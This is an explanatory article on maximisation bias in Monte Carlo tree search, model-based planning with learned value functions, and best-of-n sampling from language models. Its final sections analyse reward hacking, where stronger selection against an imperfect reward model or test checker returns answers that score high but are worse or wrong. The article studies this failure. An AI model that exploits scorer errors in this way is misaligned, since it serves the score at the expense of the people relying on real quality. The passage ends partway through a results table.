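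The advantage can also disappear in a long search. In *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024) compared the power mean with *p* = 2 to the mean on a 4×4 FrozenLake. At 8,192 simulations, the power mean earned an average reward of 0.31 and the mean 0.20. At 262,144 simulations, they earned 0.47 and 0.48, a difference well within the noise.

### What the convergence proofs cover

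The 2024 paper also reports an error in the theory of UCT. Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence proof assumes that the chance of a large error at a node falls exponentially with the number of visits. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári cast doubt on this assumption in 2009 by showing that the convergence is polynomial, and Shah, Xie and Xu later pointed out a problem with the proof. With polynomial convergence, UCB1's logarithmic bonus produces too little exploration for the proof to hold. The original analysis of the power mean had the same flaw.

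A larger bonus, *C n*^(1/4) / √*nₐ*, where *C* is a constant, fixes this. After 10,000 visits to a node, *n*^(1/4) is 10, while the factor that UCT uses instead, √(ln *n*), is about 3. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann proved that, with the larger bonus, the expected error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for both the mean and the power mean with any finite *p*. The result holds in stochastic environments, but it assumes that one action is strictly best at each node.

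The same guarantee holds when the search recognises states it has reached before. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (Tran, Mai and colleagues, 2026) merges all nodes that have the same state at the same depth, so "left, then up" and "up, then left" share their samples. On an open grid, ten moves make about a million sequences but lead to only 121 cells, so each node collects far more returns. In five stochastic planning tasks, merging helped most with small and moderate numbers of simulations. Tran and colleagues also ran their algorithm with the pure maximum, which their proof doesn't cover. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends the power mean to tasks with a continuous range of actions, which the search splits into smaller and smaller regions.

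Feldman and Domshlak (2014), in *On MABs and Separation of Concerns in Monte-Carlo Planning for MDPs*, proved that if the search uses the maximum and samples actions uniformly, the probability of choosing a wrong action falls exponentially with the number of simulations. But the constants in their bound are enormous. For a tree three steps deep, with four actions, two outcomes per action and a gap of 0.1 between the best two actions, the bound is uninformative until about 5.7 billion simulations, although the tree has only 512 paths. In their sailing experiments the algorithm did well within seconds, so the bound is far too pessimistic to help in choosing a rule.

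All these proofs concern convergence on the simulator's answer, whether or not the simulator is right.

### Why MuZero averages

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero all back up averages. Dam and colleagues (2022) blame this rule for much of the sample inefficiency of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. But several features of these programs make the error from averaging small and the error from maximising large.

The policy network directs most simulations to plausible moves. If 95% of the visits go to the best move and the rest go to moves that are 0.2 worse, the average is only 0.01 too low. The searches are also short compared with those in Coulom's experiment. MuZero's play in Atari stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. With that many simulations, the maximum in Crazy Stone was off by almost half the board.

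The values at the edge of the tree also come from a network, which makes the same error each time it evaluates a given position. Coulom's simulations were random games played by the true rules, so running more of them brought the maximum closer to the true value. If the network overrates one position by 1 point, a search that takes the maximum at every level can carry the whole point up to the root. In an average over 100 simulations, one evaluation of that position raises the result by 0.01, plus whatever the position adds by attracting further visits. The number of simulations at which the maximum became more accurate than the mean in Crazy Stone therefore doesn't predict when, or whether, it would do so in MuZero.

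### Choosing the move by visits

When the search ends, the program must choose an action. In the node with twenty visits, the action with the highest average is C, whose true value is 5, while the most visited action is A, whose true value is 6. Under a selection rule like UCB1, an action gets many visits only if its average stays high as it is tried more often. Its visit count therefore reflects both how good it looks and how well the search has tested it.

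Feldman and Domshlak cite results for slot machines that support this choice. With a version of UCB1 whose exploration factor is α, the expected loss from recommending the most played machine falls at least as fast as *n*^(−2(α − 1)), or 1/*n*² for α = 2. This rate doesn't depend on the machines' payouts, whereas the guaranteed rate for recommending the machine with the highest average does. If the gambler plays all machines equally often, the counts can't distinguish them, so the recommendation has to be based on the averages.

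Feldman and Domshlak also backed up the value of the most visited action inside the tree, which is Coulom's "robust max" with averaging at chance nodes. This led to better moves than backing up the maximum in the sailing task, but the two rules performed about equally in five other planning tasks.

Visit counts are slow to reflect the discovery that a move is worse than it looked. Suppose move A has 800 visits and an average return of 0.6, and move B has 200 visits and an average of 0.5. The search then finds a strong reply to A, and each further visit to A returns only 0.2. Ignoring the exploration bonus, A needs another 267 visits before its average drops below B's, because the old returns are still in the sum. B then needs 868 more visits to overtake A's count. If time runs out during those 868 visits, a program that chooses the most-visited move will still play A, even though B has the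 higher average.

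## Searching beyond the value function's training data

A value network learns from the states its agent visits during training. A good Breakout agent keeps its paddle under the ball, so its training data contains very few states in which the paddle moves away from a falling ball. Tree search expands actions that the agent would almost never take, so it uses the network to evaluate states that were rare in training.

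The network can overestimate or underestimate the value of unfamiliar states. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a value function trained without search greatly underestimated the returns of a much stronger agent on a running task, and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. But a search looks for the highest score, so it favors states whose values are overestimated.

### Lookahead that lowered Atari scores

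In an early demonstration, *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) added search at play time to agents that had reached superhuman Atari scores without it, with no further training. The search tried every sequence of up to four actions, scored each by the sum of its rewards plus the network's value for the final state, and took the first action of the best sequence. It used the Atari emulator itself as its model, so only the final value could be wrong.

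The search often lowered the score, in some games to the level of random play, even though more information about the future should help. The drop was largest with one step of lookahead.

In one Breakout frame, for example, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. The network's values for the current state rank "left" first. But after one simulated step, the state that follows "left" has the lowest value. That value is reasonable, because the agent is about to lose the game. The states that follow the other actions were rare in the network's training data, so it gives them values closer to a higher average. The search therefore moves the paddle right.

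One-step search chose the same action as the original agent in 18% of Breakout states and 1.96% of Frostbite states. Random choices would match the agent's 25% of the time in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% of the time in Frostbite, which has 18. The search agreed with the agent less often than chance, which suggests a systematic bias against the familiar action.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) had found that MuZero's performance collapsed in a similar way when they replaced its usual search with a breadth-first one, which expands every action in turn. This happened even with the true simulator. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, expanding all five actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network without search. MuZero's usual search suffers less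 because its policy network keeps most simulations on familiar actions. Even so, in unfamiliar Minipacman mazes, its performance with the true simulator began to fall at 3,125 simulations per move.

### The bias gap

Hallak and colleagues derived how large an advantage the unfamiliar actions get. Suppose there are *A* actions and the search tries all sequences of *d* actions. The agent's own first choice leads to *A*ᵈ⁻¹ final states, and the other first actions together lead to *A*ᵈ − *A*ᵈ⁻¹, which is roughly *A*ᵈ. The noise in the value estimates has standard deviation σₒ for final states reached through the agent's own choice and a larger σₑ for the rest. As a worst case, all final states within each group have the same true value and the same rewards along the paths to them, so their estimates differ only because of noise.

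The highest of *n* normal estimates with standard deviation σ is too high by about σ(√(2 ln *n*) − ½). Substituting the two numbers of final states and subtracting gives the *bias gap*:

$$G \approx \sqrt{2\ln A}\,\bigl(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_e - \sigma_o)$$

The table gives the gap for σₒ = 1.

| Actions | σₑ | Depth 2 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
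| 4 | 2 | 2.54 | 3.28 |
| 18 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 18 | 2 | 3.90 | 4.95 |

With equal noise, the unfamiliar actions have only a small advantage, which comes from their larger number of final states and shrinks with depth. With twice the noise, the advantage is several times larger and grows with depth. In every case, it also increases with the number of actions, which fits the result that Frostbite suffered most.

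The approximation is poor at depth 1, but the exact bias is easy to calculate. The agent's own action leads to a single final state, so its value estimate involves no maximum and has no bias. With σₑ = 2, the highest estimate among the other actions is too high by an average of 1.69 when there are four actions in total, and 3.59 when there are 18.

The search multiplies the final value by γᵈ, so the advantage at the root is γᵈ*G*. At great depth, γᵈ shrinks faster than √*d* grows, and the advantage disappears. The score then consists almost entirely of simulated rewards, which are exact here. But for γ = 0.99, the advantage keeps growing until a depth of about 50, and at depth 4 discounting removes only 4% of *G*. Discounting therefore explains little about the searches that Hallak and colleagues ran.

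### Correcting the search

The correction subtracts γᵈ*G* from the score of every action except the agent's own choice. Under the assumptions above, the agent's choice then has the higher expected score exactly when it is the better action.

The search estimates the two noise levels in the correction from the *Bellman error* δ, the difference between an action's value before and after one step of lookahead. Treated as two samples of the same quantity, these values have a variance of δ²/2, so δ/√2 replaces σ in the formula. The search uses the error of the agent's own action for the first noise level and the average error of the other actions for the second. The average error was 1.5 times as large for the other actions as for the agent's own in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. If the error in a Breakout state is 1 for the agent's own action and averages 1.5 for the others, a depth-2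 search subtracts about 1.1 from the value of every unfamiliar action.

With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth in all the games tested. At depth 4, the search more than doubled the original agent's score in several games and reached roughly five times that score in BeamRider. Asteroids was the only game where the uncorrected search did equally well. Hallak and colleagues tuned a multiplier for the penalty, so the results are stronger evidence for penalising unfamiliar actions than for the exact size of the penalty.

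The derivation assumes that errors average zero, but in the Breakout frame the network overestimates the value of every unfamiliar state. A Bellman error also measures only whether two estimates agree. If the network overestimates a state and its successor by the same amount, the error is close to zero and the search subtracts almost nothing.

Training with search gave better results. Hallak and colleagues trained new agents for two days with the uncorrected search choosing every action. Agents using depth 4 outscored those using depth 1 in all five games. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they scored 4,021 points against 1,644. Hallak and colleagues concluded that training with search avoids the shift to unfamiliar states, but later work on simulated robots found that some agents trained this way still face it.

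### A perfect model and a failed search

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) begins with a task where search fails without any overestimation. The agent starts at one end of a chain, with a reward at the other. One action moves it forward, and every other action sends it to a dead end worth 0. The planner has a perfect model and value function. It samples *m* random sequences of *n* actions and takes the best.

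Only one of the *Aⁿ* sequences avoids the dead end, so the probability of finding it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the probability of finding the reward at least once is 0.63 at a horizon of 3 and 10⁻⁷ at a horizon of 10. Reaching 0.63 at the longer horizon would take about ten billion samples. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would reach the reward every time.

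Practical planners therefore use a policy to propose some of the sequences. If the policy picks the right action 90% of the time, a ten-step proposal is right at every step with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Planners also keep the horizon short, often to three steps, and rely on a value function for everything after that. The accuracy of the value estimates at the end of those steps then limits how good the search can be.

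### Adding search to MR.Q

Chang and colleagues compared two agents that control simulated robots. TD-MPC2 searches before every action. It samples 512 three-step action sequences, 24 of them from its policy network, and scores each by the predicted rewards plus the value of the last state. It then samples new sequences around the best 64, repeats this for six rounds, and carries out the first action of one of the best sequences. MR.Q learns a similar model, but only to help its networks represent the state, and its policy network chooses actions without search.

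The researchers added the same search to MR.Q and used it to choose actions in both training and testing. MR.Q's average score on five Gym robots fell from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an older search-free algorithm. Its Walker2d score fell from 6,039 points to 169. On the DeepMind Control benchmark, its average fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But on HumanoidBench tasks where the robot has hands, the search raised its score from 0.31 to 0.38.

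Across 17 tasks from Gym and DeepMind Control, search made MR.Q worse in 16 and improved TD-MPC2 in 12. Model inaccuracy doesn't explain why search hurt MR.Q, because its model had a smaller prediction error than TD-MPC2's in 13 of the 17 tasks.

Chang and colleagues then compared each agent's value estimates with the returns it earned. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every task. Ant, the only task where search helped MR.Q, had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were still much too high in the five tasks where search hurt it. This evidence is correlational, but overestimation matches the drops in performance much better than model error does.

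### When the search gathers the data

The overestimation comes from a mismatch between the policy that gathers the data and the policy that the value function describes. Both agents update the value of an action towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where π is the policy network. During training, the agent carries out the search's actions, so the data show what follows from them. But the update uses the value of the action that π would choose in the next state, which the agent may never have tried. Using the search to choose that action would remove the mismatch, but it would require a search for each of the 256 examples in every update.

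In the Atari experiments the mismatch was reversed, because the network had learned from the original policy's data and the search went beyond that data at play time. In both cases the agent relies on values for actions it has rarely taken.

Taking the maximum over noisy value estimates, as in the Q-learning studied by Thrun and Schwartz, can cause overestimation even on states like those in the value function's training data. An agent that acts on its own values corrects some of these errors because it tries the actions it overrates, as UCB1 does, but search can prevent this correction.

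*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small graph of six states and two endings, one of which the agent overrates. When the agent starts on the left, one step of lookahead is enough to find the path to a reward of 10. The agent always takes that path and never visits the overrated ending, so the error remains. When the agent starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse ending. An agent without lookahead would have gone to the overrated ending at once and corrected its value.

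Maximisation still contributes to the errors, because training pushes π towards the actions with the highest estimated values and so tends to favour overrated ones. The mismatch then keeps those errors in place, because the agent carries out the search's action instead of π's. More data from the same search may not include the missing actions.

Lin and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's values exceeded the true returns of its policy network by 15% for a hopping robot with four action dimensions and by 231% for a dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, the excess was 746% on one task and 2,159% on another. The search's returns may be much higher than the policy network's, but Chang and colleagues still found overestimation when they compared the values with the search's returns.

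A short search guarantees little protection against value errors. In Lin and colleagues' performance bound, planning *H* steps ahead multiplies the effect of these errors by at most γᴴ⁻¹ compared with acting greedily. For three steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.98, a reduction of about 2%.

### The minimum of ten value functions

Chang and colleagues' own agent, MRS.Q, adds search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten values both in the update and at the end of each simulated sequence:

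$$r + \gamma \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,10\}} Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

The ten networks start from different random weights. Their values tend to be similar for familiar actions, where the data constrain them, and to differ elsewhere. If their values for one sequence range from 48 to 52 with a mean of 50, and for another from 20 to 90 with a mean of 55, a search that uses the mean picks the second sequence, while one that uses the minimum picks the first. The minimum is a simple form of lower confidence bound. If the ten errors were independent and normal, it would on average lie 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the penalty grows with the spread of the values. Using the minimum does not remove an overestimate that all ten networks share.

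| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q has the highest score in three of the four columns, but only its lead on HumanoidBench with hands is large. Its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of MR.Q, which does not use search, on Gym and that of TD-MPC2 on HumanoidBench without hands. On DeepMind Control, MRS.Q does slightly but clearly worse than MR.Q. It also took 53 hours to train on one Gym task, compared with 10 for MR.Q, and most of the extra time was spent on search.

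The ablations show which changes mattered. Each row gives the change in MRS.Q's score after one alteration.

| Alteration | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of 2 drawn at random from the 10 | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
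| Mean of the 10 inside the search | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Random exploration noise restored | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| State normalisation removed | −0.28 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The number of value functions matters most, and the gains level off at about ten. Replacing the minimum with the mean inside the search also lowers the scores, so using the minimum only in training isn't enough. The −0.33 for Gym in that row probably understates the loss, since the scores for the individual robots average 0.82, which is 0.72 below MRS.Q. Taking the minimum of ten also helped TD-MPC2, most on HumanoidBench with hands, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.33.

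These ablations show that search needs the minimum. They don't include MR.Q with ten value functions and no search, so they don't show how much of MRS.Q's advantage over MR.Q comes from search and how much from the larger ensemble.

Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepMind Control benefits less because its rewards are smoother and its episodes don't end early when the robot falls. Results on individual tasks also suggest that taking the minimum can be too cautious. On a pendulum swing-up task, MRS.Q averaged 829 points with two value functions, 577 with ten and 424 with twenty. On a similar task with a two-link arm, the averages were 604, 468 and 304. The pendulum results varied widely between runs, but the averages on both tasks fell as the ensemble grew. In such tasks the agent has to reach an unfamiliar upright position before it can learn that the position is valuable, and taking the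 minimum lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar positions.

### Keeping the policy close to the search

Other researchers reduce the mismatch by changing the policy network. Lin and colleagues train it to maximise

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)$$

Here μ is the distribution of actions from the search that gathered the data. The α term keeps the policy varied, and the β term penalises actions that the search was unlikely to take. As a result, the value update evaluates fewer actions missing from the data. The change added fewer than ten lines of code and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench with hands. On two tasks, a policy that only imitated the search did almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from avoiding actions missing from the data.

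*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) also trains the policy to imitate the search, but computes value targets by running the current policy through the learned model. The targets therefore reflect the current policy, but they also include the model's errors. *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop in which the policy proposes actions, the search improves them, and the policy learns from the result.

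Chang and colleagues object that the search is an unstable target. They compared the actions chosen at intervals of 1,000 training steps and found that the search's choices changed much more than the policy network's. In their tests on HumanoidBench with hands, MRS.Q scored 0.58, compared with 0.44 for Lin and colleagues' method, 0.38 for *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* and 0.23 for Zhan and colleagues' method. But on DeepMind Control, *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* had the best score, 0.86. Where overestimation is less severe, keeping the policy close to the search can therefore work better than the minimum.

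The approaches can also be combined. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) starts from the method of Lin and colleagues and subtracts a penalty from the value at the end of each simulated sequence. The penalty is the standard deviation of the value functions' estimates times a factor that rises when the estimates disagree more than usual. The factor is at most 0.5, so the penalty is milder than taking the minimum of ten estimates. The paper's method also uses more observed rewards in the value targets and gives more weight to imitating successful episodes.

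The combined method raised the average score on 8 of 13 HumanoidBench tasks and lowered it on 5. The score rose from 98 to 387 on the hardest balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task, but fell from 852 to 658 on running. Without the disagreement penalty, the balancing score was 206 and the hurdles score was 296. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the full method's results varied so much between runs that the size of the penalty's contribution is uncertain.

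## Best-of-n sampling from language models

In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes all *n* candidate answers, whereas TD-MPC2's policy network proposes only a few of the action sequences in each search. Each candidate is therefore something the model might have written anyway, but the program still takes a maximum over imperfect scores. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors don't average out as *n* grows.

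### How selection changes the output distribution

Let *u* be the fraction of the model's output that scores below a given answer. For a single sample, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, it has the density *n uⁿ⁻¹*, the same as for the best of *n* rollouts. This density is never higher than *n*, so selection can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely.

The same limit applies to any set of bad answers, and the proof needs no assumptions about the scorer. Let *b* be the probability that one sample falls in the set. Best-of-*n* can return a bad answer only if at least one of the *n* samples is bad, so

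$$P_n(\text{bad}) \;\le\; 1-(1-b)^n \;\le\; nb$$

If the model writes a harmful answer once in 100,000 samples, the best of 100 is harmful at most once in 1,000, even if the scorer prefers harmful answers. The limit is less comforting when *n* is large. If *b* is one in 1,000 and the scorer ranks bad answers first, the best of 1,000 is bad 63% of the time. (A search that picks among *n* candidates at each of *D* reasoning steps has a much looser limit of *nᴰ*.)

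The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the overall change from the base model. It is the average, over the answers that selection returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\,du \;=\; \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The middle step uses the average of ln *u* under this density, which is −1/*n*. The divergence is 1.4 for *n* = 10, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If some answers tie or come up repeatedly, the formula is an upper bound. For example, a model that always produces the same answer has a divergence of zero for every *n*. Because the divergence grows logarithmically, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-*n* as already regularised towards the base model unless *n* grows exponentially.

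### Why more samples can lower quality

Staying close to the base model doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer measures it exactly, except that it overrates one answer in 1,000 by 10 points, regardless of quality.

| *n* | Chance that some answer is overrated | Average winning score | Average true quality |
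|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.69 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10.4 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 11.5 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 13.2 | 3.24 |

True quality peaks near *n* = 140, when 87% of searches still contain no overrated answer. Beyond that, the search increasingly selects an overrated answer, whose true quality is usually ordinary. The score keeps rising throughout, so it does not reveal the decline. Quality recovers at very large *n* because each search then contains many overrated answers, and the scorer still ranks those correctly among themselves.

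Maximisation bias alone doesn't cause such a fall. If the scorer instead added independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 to each answer's true quality, the winner's true quality would average half its score, by the shrinkage formula in Smith and Winkler's remedy. The score would be far too high, but quality would still rise with *n*. Quality falls only if answers with extreme scores are worse on average than answers with high but less extreme scores.

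### Gao and colleagues' measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall systematically. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used "gold" scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand for true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a smaller model and scored those answers with the gold model.

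With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Since divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, the gain declines slowly as *n* increases. If the peak came at *n* = 1,000 and the formula held far enough, the gain would return to zero at about *n* = 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

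More training data gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also pointed out that independent normal noise can't produce the decline they observed, so the small reward models must have had some other kind of error.

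### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the rise-then-fall case, the *hacking threshold* is the strength of selection beyond which true quality falls while the score and the divergence keep growing.

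They state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. In the table above, quality rises, falls and rises again. Capping it at ±10 and then adding 10 would satisfy their condition without visibly changing that pattern. The theorem does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

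To find the threshold, their algorithm HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both the ordinary score and a true one, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive for routine use. It converts the ordinary scores to ranks *u* and computes the average true quality *g*(*u*) at each rank. It then solves for the *n* at which more selection stops helping:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

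In the example with overrated answers, the equation has one solution at the peak, near *n* = 140, and another at the bottom of the dip, between 2,000 and 3,000, so a user should check which one the algorithm has found.

Khalaf and colleagues apply the same method to two weaker forms of selection. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of the *n* answers at random, with probability proportional to *e* raised to λ times its score. At λ = 0 all *n* answers are equally likely, and at large λ the method almost always picks the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-*n* with that many samples.

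Best-of-Poisson uses a random sample size to approximate the distribution that achieves the highest average score for a given divergence from the base model. Computing that distribution directly requires summing over every possible continuation of the text. When scores are evenly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 of the optimal distribution's at the same average score. Best-of-Poisson has a single setting, μ, which can vary continuously. It doesn't make the scorer more accurate, and true quality rises and falls much as it does under best-of-*n*.

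One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a score that matched true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. When this reversal affected the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-*n* beat ordinary best-of-*n* by about 10% from *n* = 50 onwards. A more realistic test followed Gao and colleagues' design and trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some sets. Where quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, choosing the right *n*, μ or λ kept quality at its peak. Where the reward model's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, it was best not to select at all.

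Tuning limits the damage from a bad scorer but adds no new information about individual answers. Another approach is to penalise uncertain reward-model scores. Huang and colleagues analyse this approach in terms of how well the base model covers good answers.

### How the tail of the error decides the curve

In the overrated-answer example, quality eventually recovered because every error had the same size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results for errors that can be any size. It models the score as true quality *V* plus an independent error *X*, and studies the average of *V* among answers that score above a threshold *t*. Best-of-*n* with a large *n* has a similar effect to a high threshold.

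If the error *X* is *heavy-tailed*, extreme errors are not very rare, and a very high score almost always comes from one huge error on an answer of ordinary quality. As *t* rises, the average of *V* then returns to the base model's average, so selection no longer improves quality, provided that the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than that of *X*. If the tail of *X* is light enough, a high score usually requires high quality as well, and the average of *V* grows without limit as long as quality has no upper bound.

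Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. This is only partly reassuring, because their favourable result also requires the error to be independent of quality, and they expect real errors to depend on it.

The consequences of dropping independence are clearest when answers are simply correct or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model best-of-*n* as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, respectively. Best-of-*n* tends to select the kind of answer with the higher mean when *n* is small, but selects the kind with the larger standard deviation when *n* is large, because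 the maximum score of that kind grows faster with *n*.

Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread. The two maxima are about equal at

$$n^\star = e^{\,g^2/2}, \qquad\text{where } g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

With means 3 points apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, *n*\* is about 90. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 raises *n*\* to about 66 million, so a small change in spread can determine whether the decline is seen in practice. Reward hacking does not require heavy tails, since normal distributions have light ones. It is enough that scores vary more among wrong answers than among right ones.

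### Pass/fail checkers

Unit tests for a computer program accept or reject each answer instead of ranking it. The search returns one of the accepted answers, or nothing if none passes. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 30% of the model's samples are right, an accepted answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7} = 90\%$$

If only 1% of samples are right, the probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 17%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but neither figure depends on *n*.

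Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate on a single problem. If a sample passes with probability *s*, and is both right and accepted with probability *a*, then

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr)$$

| *n* | 30% of samples right: returns right / wrong answer | 1% of samples right: returns right / wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% / 3.5% | 1% / 5% |
| 10 | 88% / 10% | 8% / 38% |
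| 100 | 90% / 10% | 17% / 83% |

The success rate on a given problem never falls as *n* grows, whereas with a reward model it can. All accepted answers count equally, so extra samples can't push the choice towards more extreme errors. But on the hard problem, going from 1 sample to 100 mostly replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this ceiling on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Programs were accepted if they passed the original unit tests, and much more thorough tests determined which were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples would let them match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

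They also penalized wrong answers. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation, and at high enough penalties it was zero.

The number of useful attempts is finite because tasks differ in difficulty, even though each new sample is as good as the last. Suppose half the problems are like the 30% column above, half are like the 1% column, and a wrong answer loses as much value as a right one gains. The easy problems are mostly finished after a few attempts, and later attempts mainly produce wrong answers to hard ones. The average value per problem is 0.11 with one attempt, peaks at 0.26 with six, and drops to 0.06 with 100. Stroebl and colleagues found the same split between easy and hard tasks in their data, although for some weaker models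 the share of wrong answers grew much more slowly with the number of attempts.

### Exact checkers

An exact checker accepts no wrong answers, so the ceiling on the success rate is 100%. If the checker also accepts every right answer and each sample is right with probability *p*, the success rate with *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, the search succeeds 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 459. Extra samples take more computation but never make the result worse. If the checker rejects some right answers, the search needs more samples but reaches the same ceiling, unless the checker rejects every right answer the model can produce.

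Stroebl and colleagues give as their main example proof checkers, which guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement. The remaining risk is that the statement doesn't express the intended problem.

For most other tasks, sampling produces a right answer much more often than selection methods choose one. *Solve coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, which is also the success rate with a perfect checker. Iyengar reports that with repeated sampling on 128 competition maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% solve coverage, but taking the most common answer solved only about 43%.

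### Reward models and checkers in 2026

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models from near the top of RewardBench 2, a current ranking. They sampled 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering maths, formal proofs and programming contests. In about 71% of cases, right answers had a higher average score, but wrong answers had a larger spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, this is the condition for accuracy to decline eventually as *n* grows. Yet average accuracy was still rising at *n* = 8,192 for the four reward models below. The decline appears in the subset they classed as reward hacking.

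| Reward model | All problems, *n* = 32 | All problems, *n* = 8,192 | Hacking cases, *n* = 32 | Hacking cases, *n* = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
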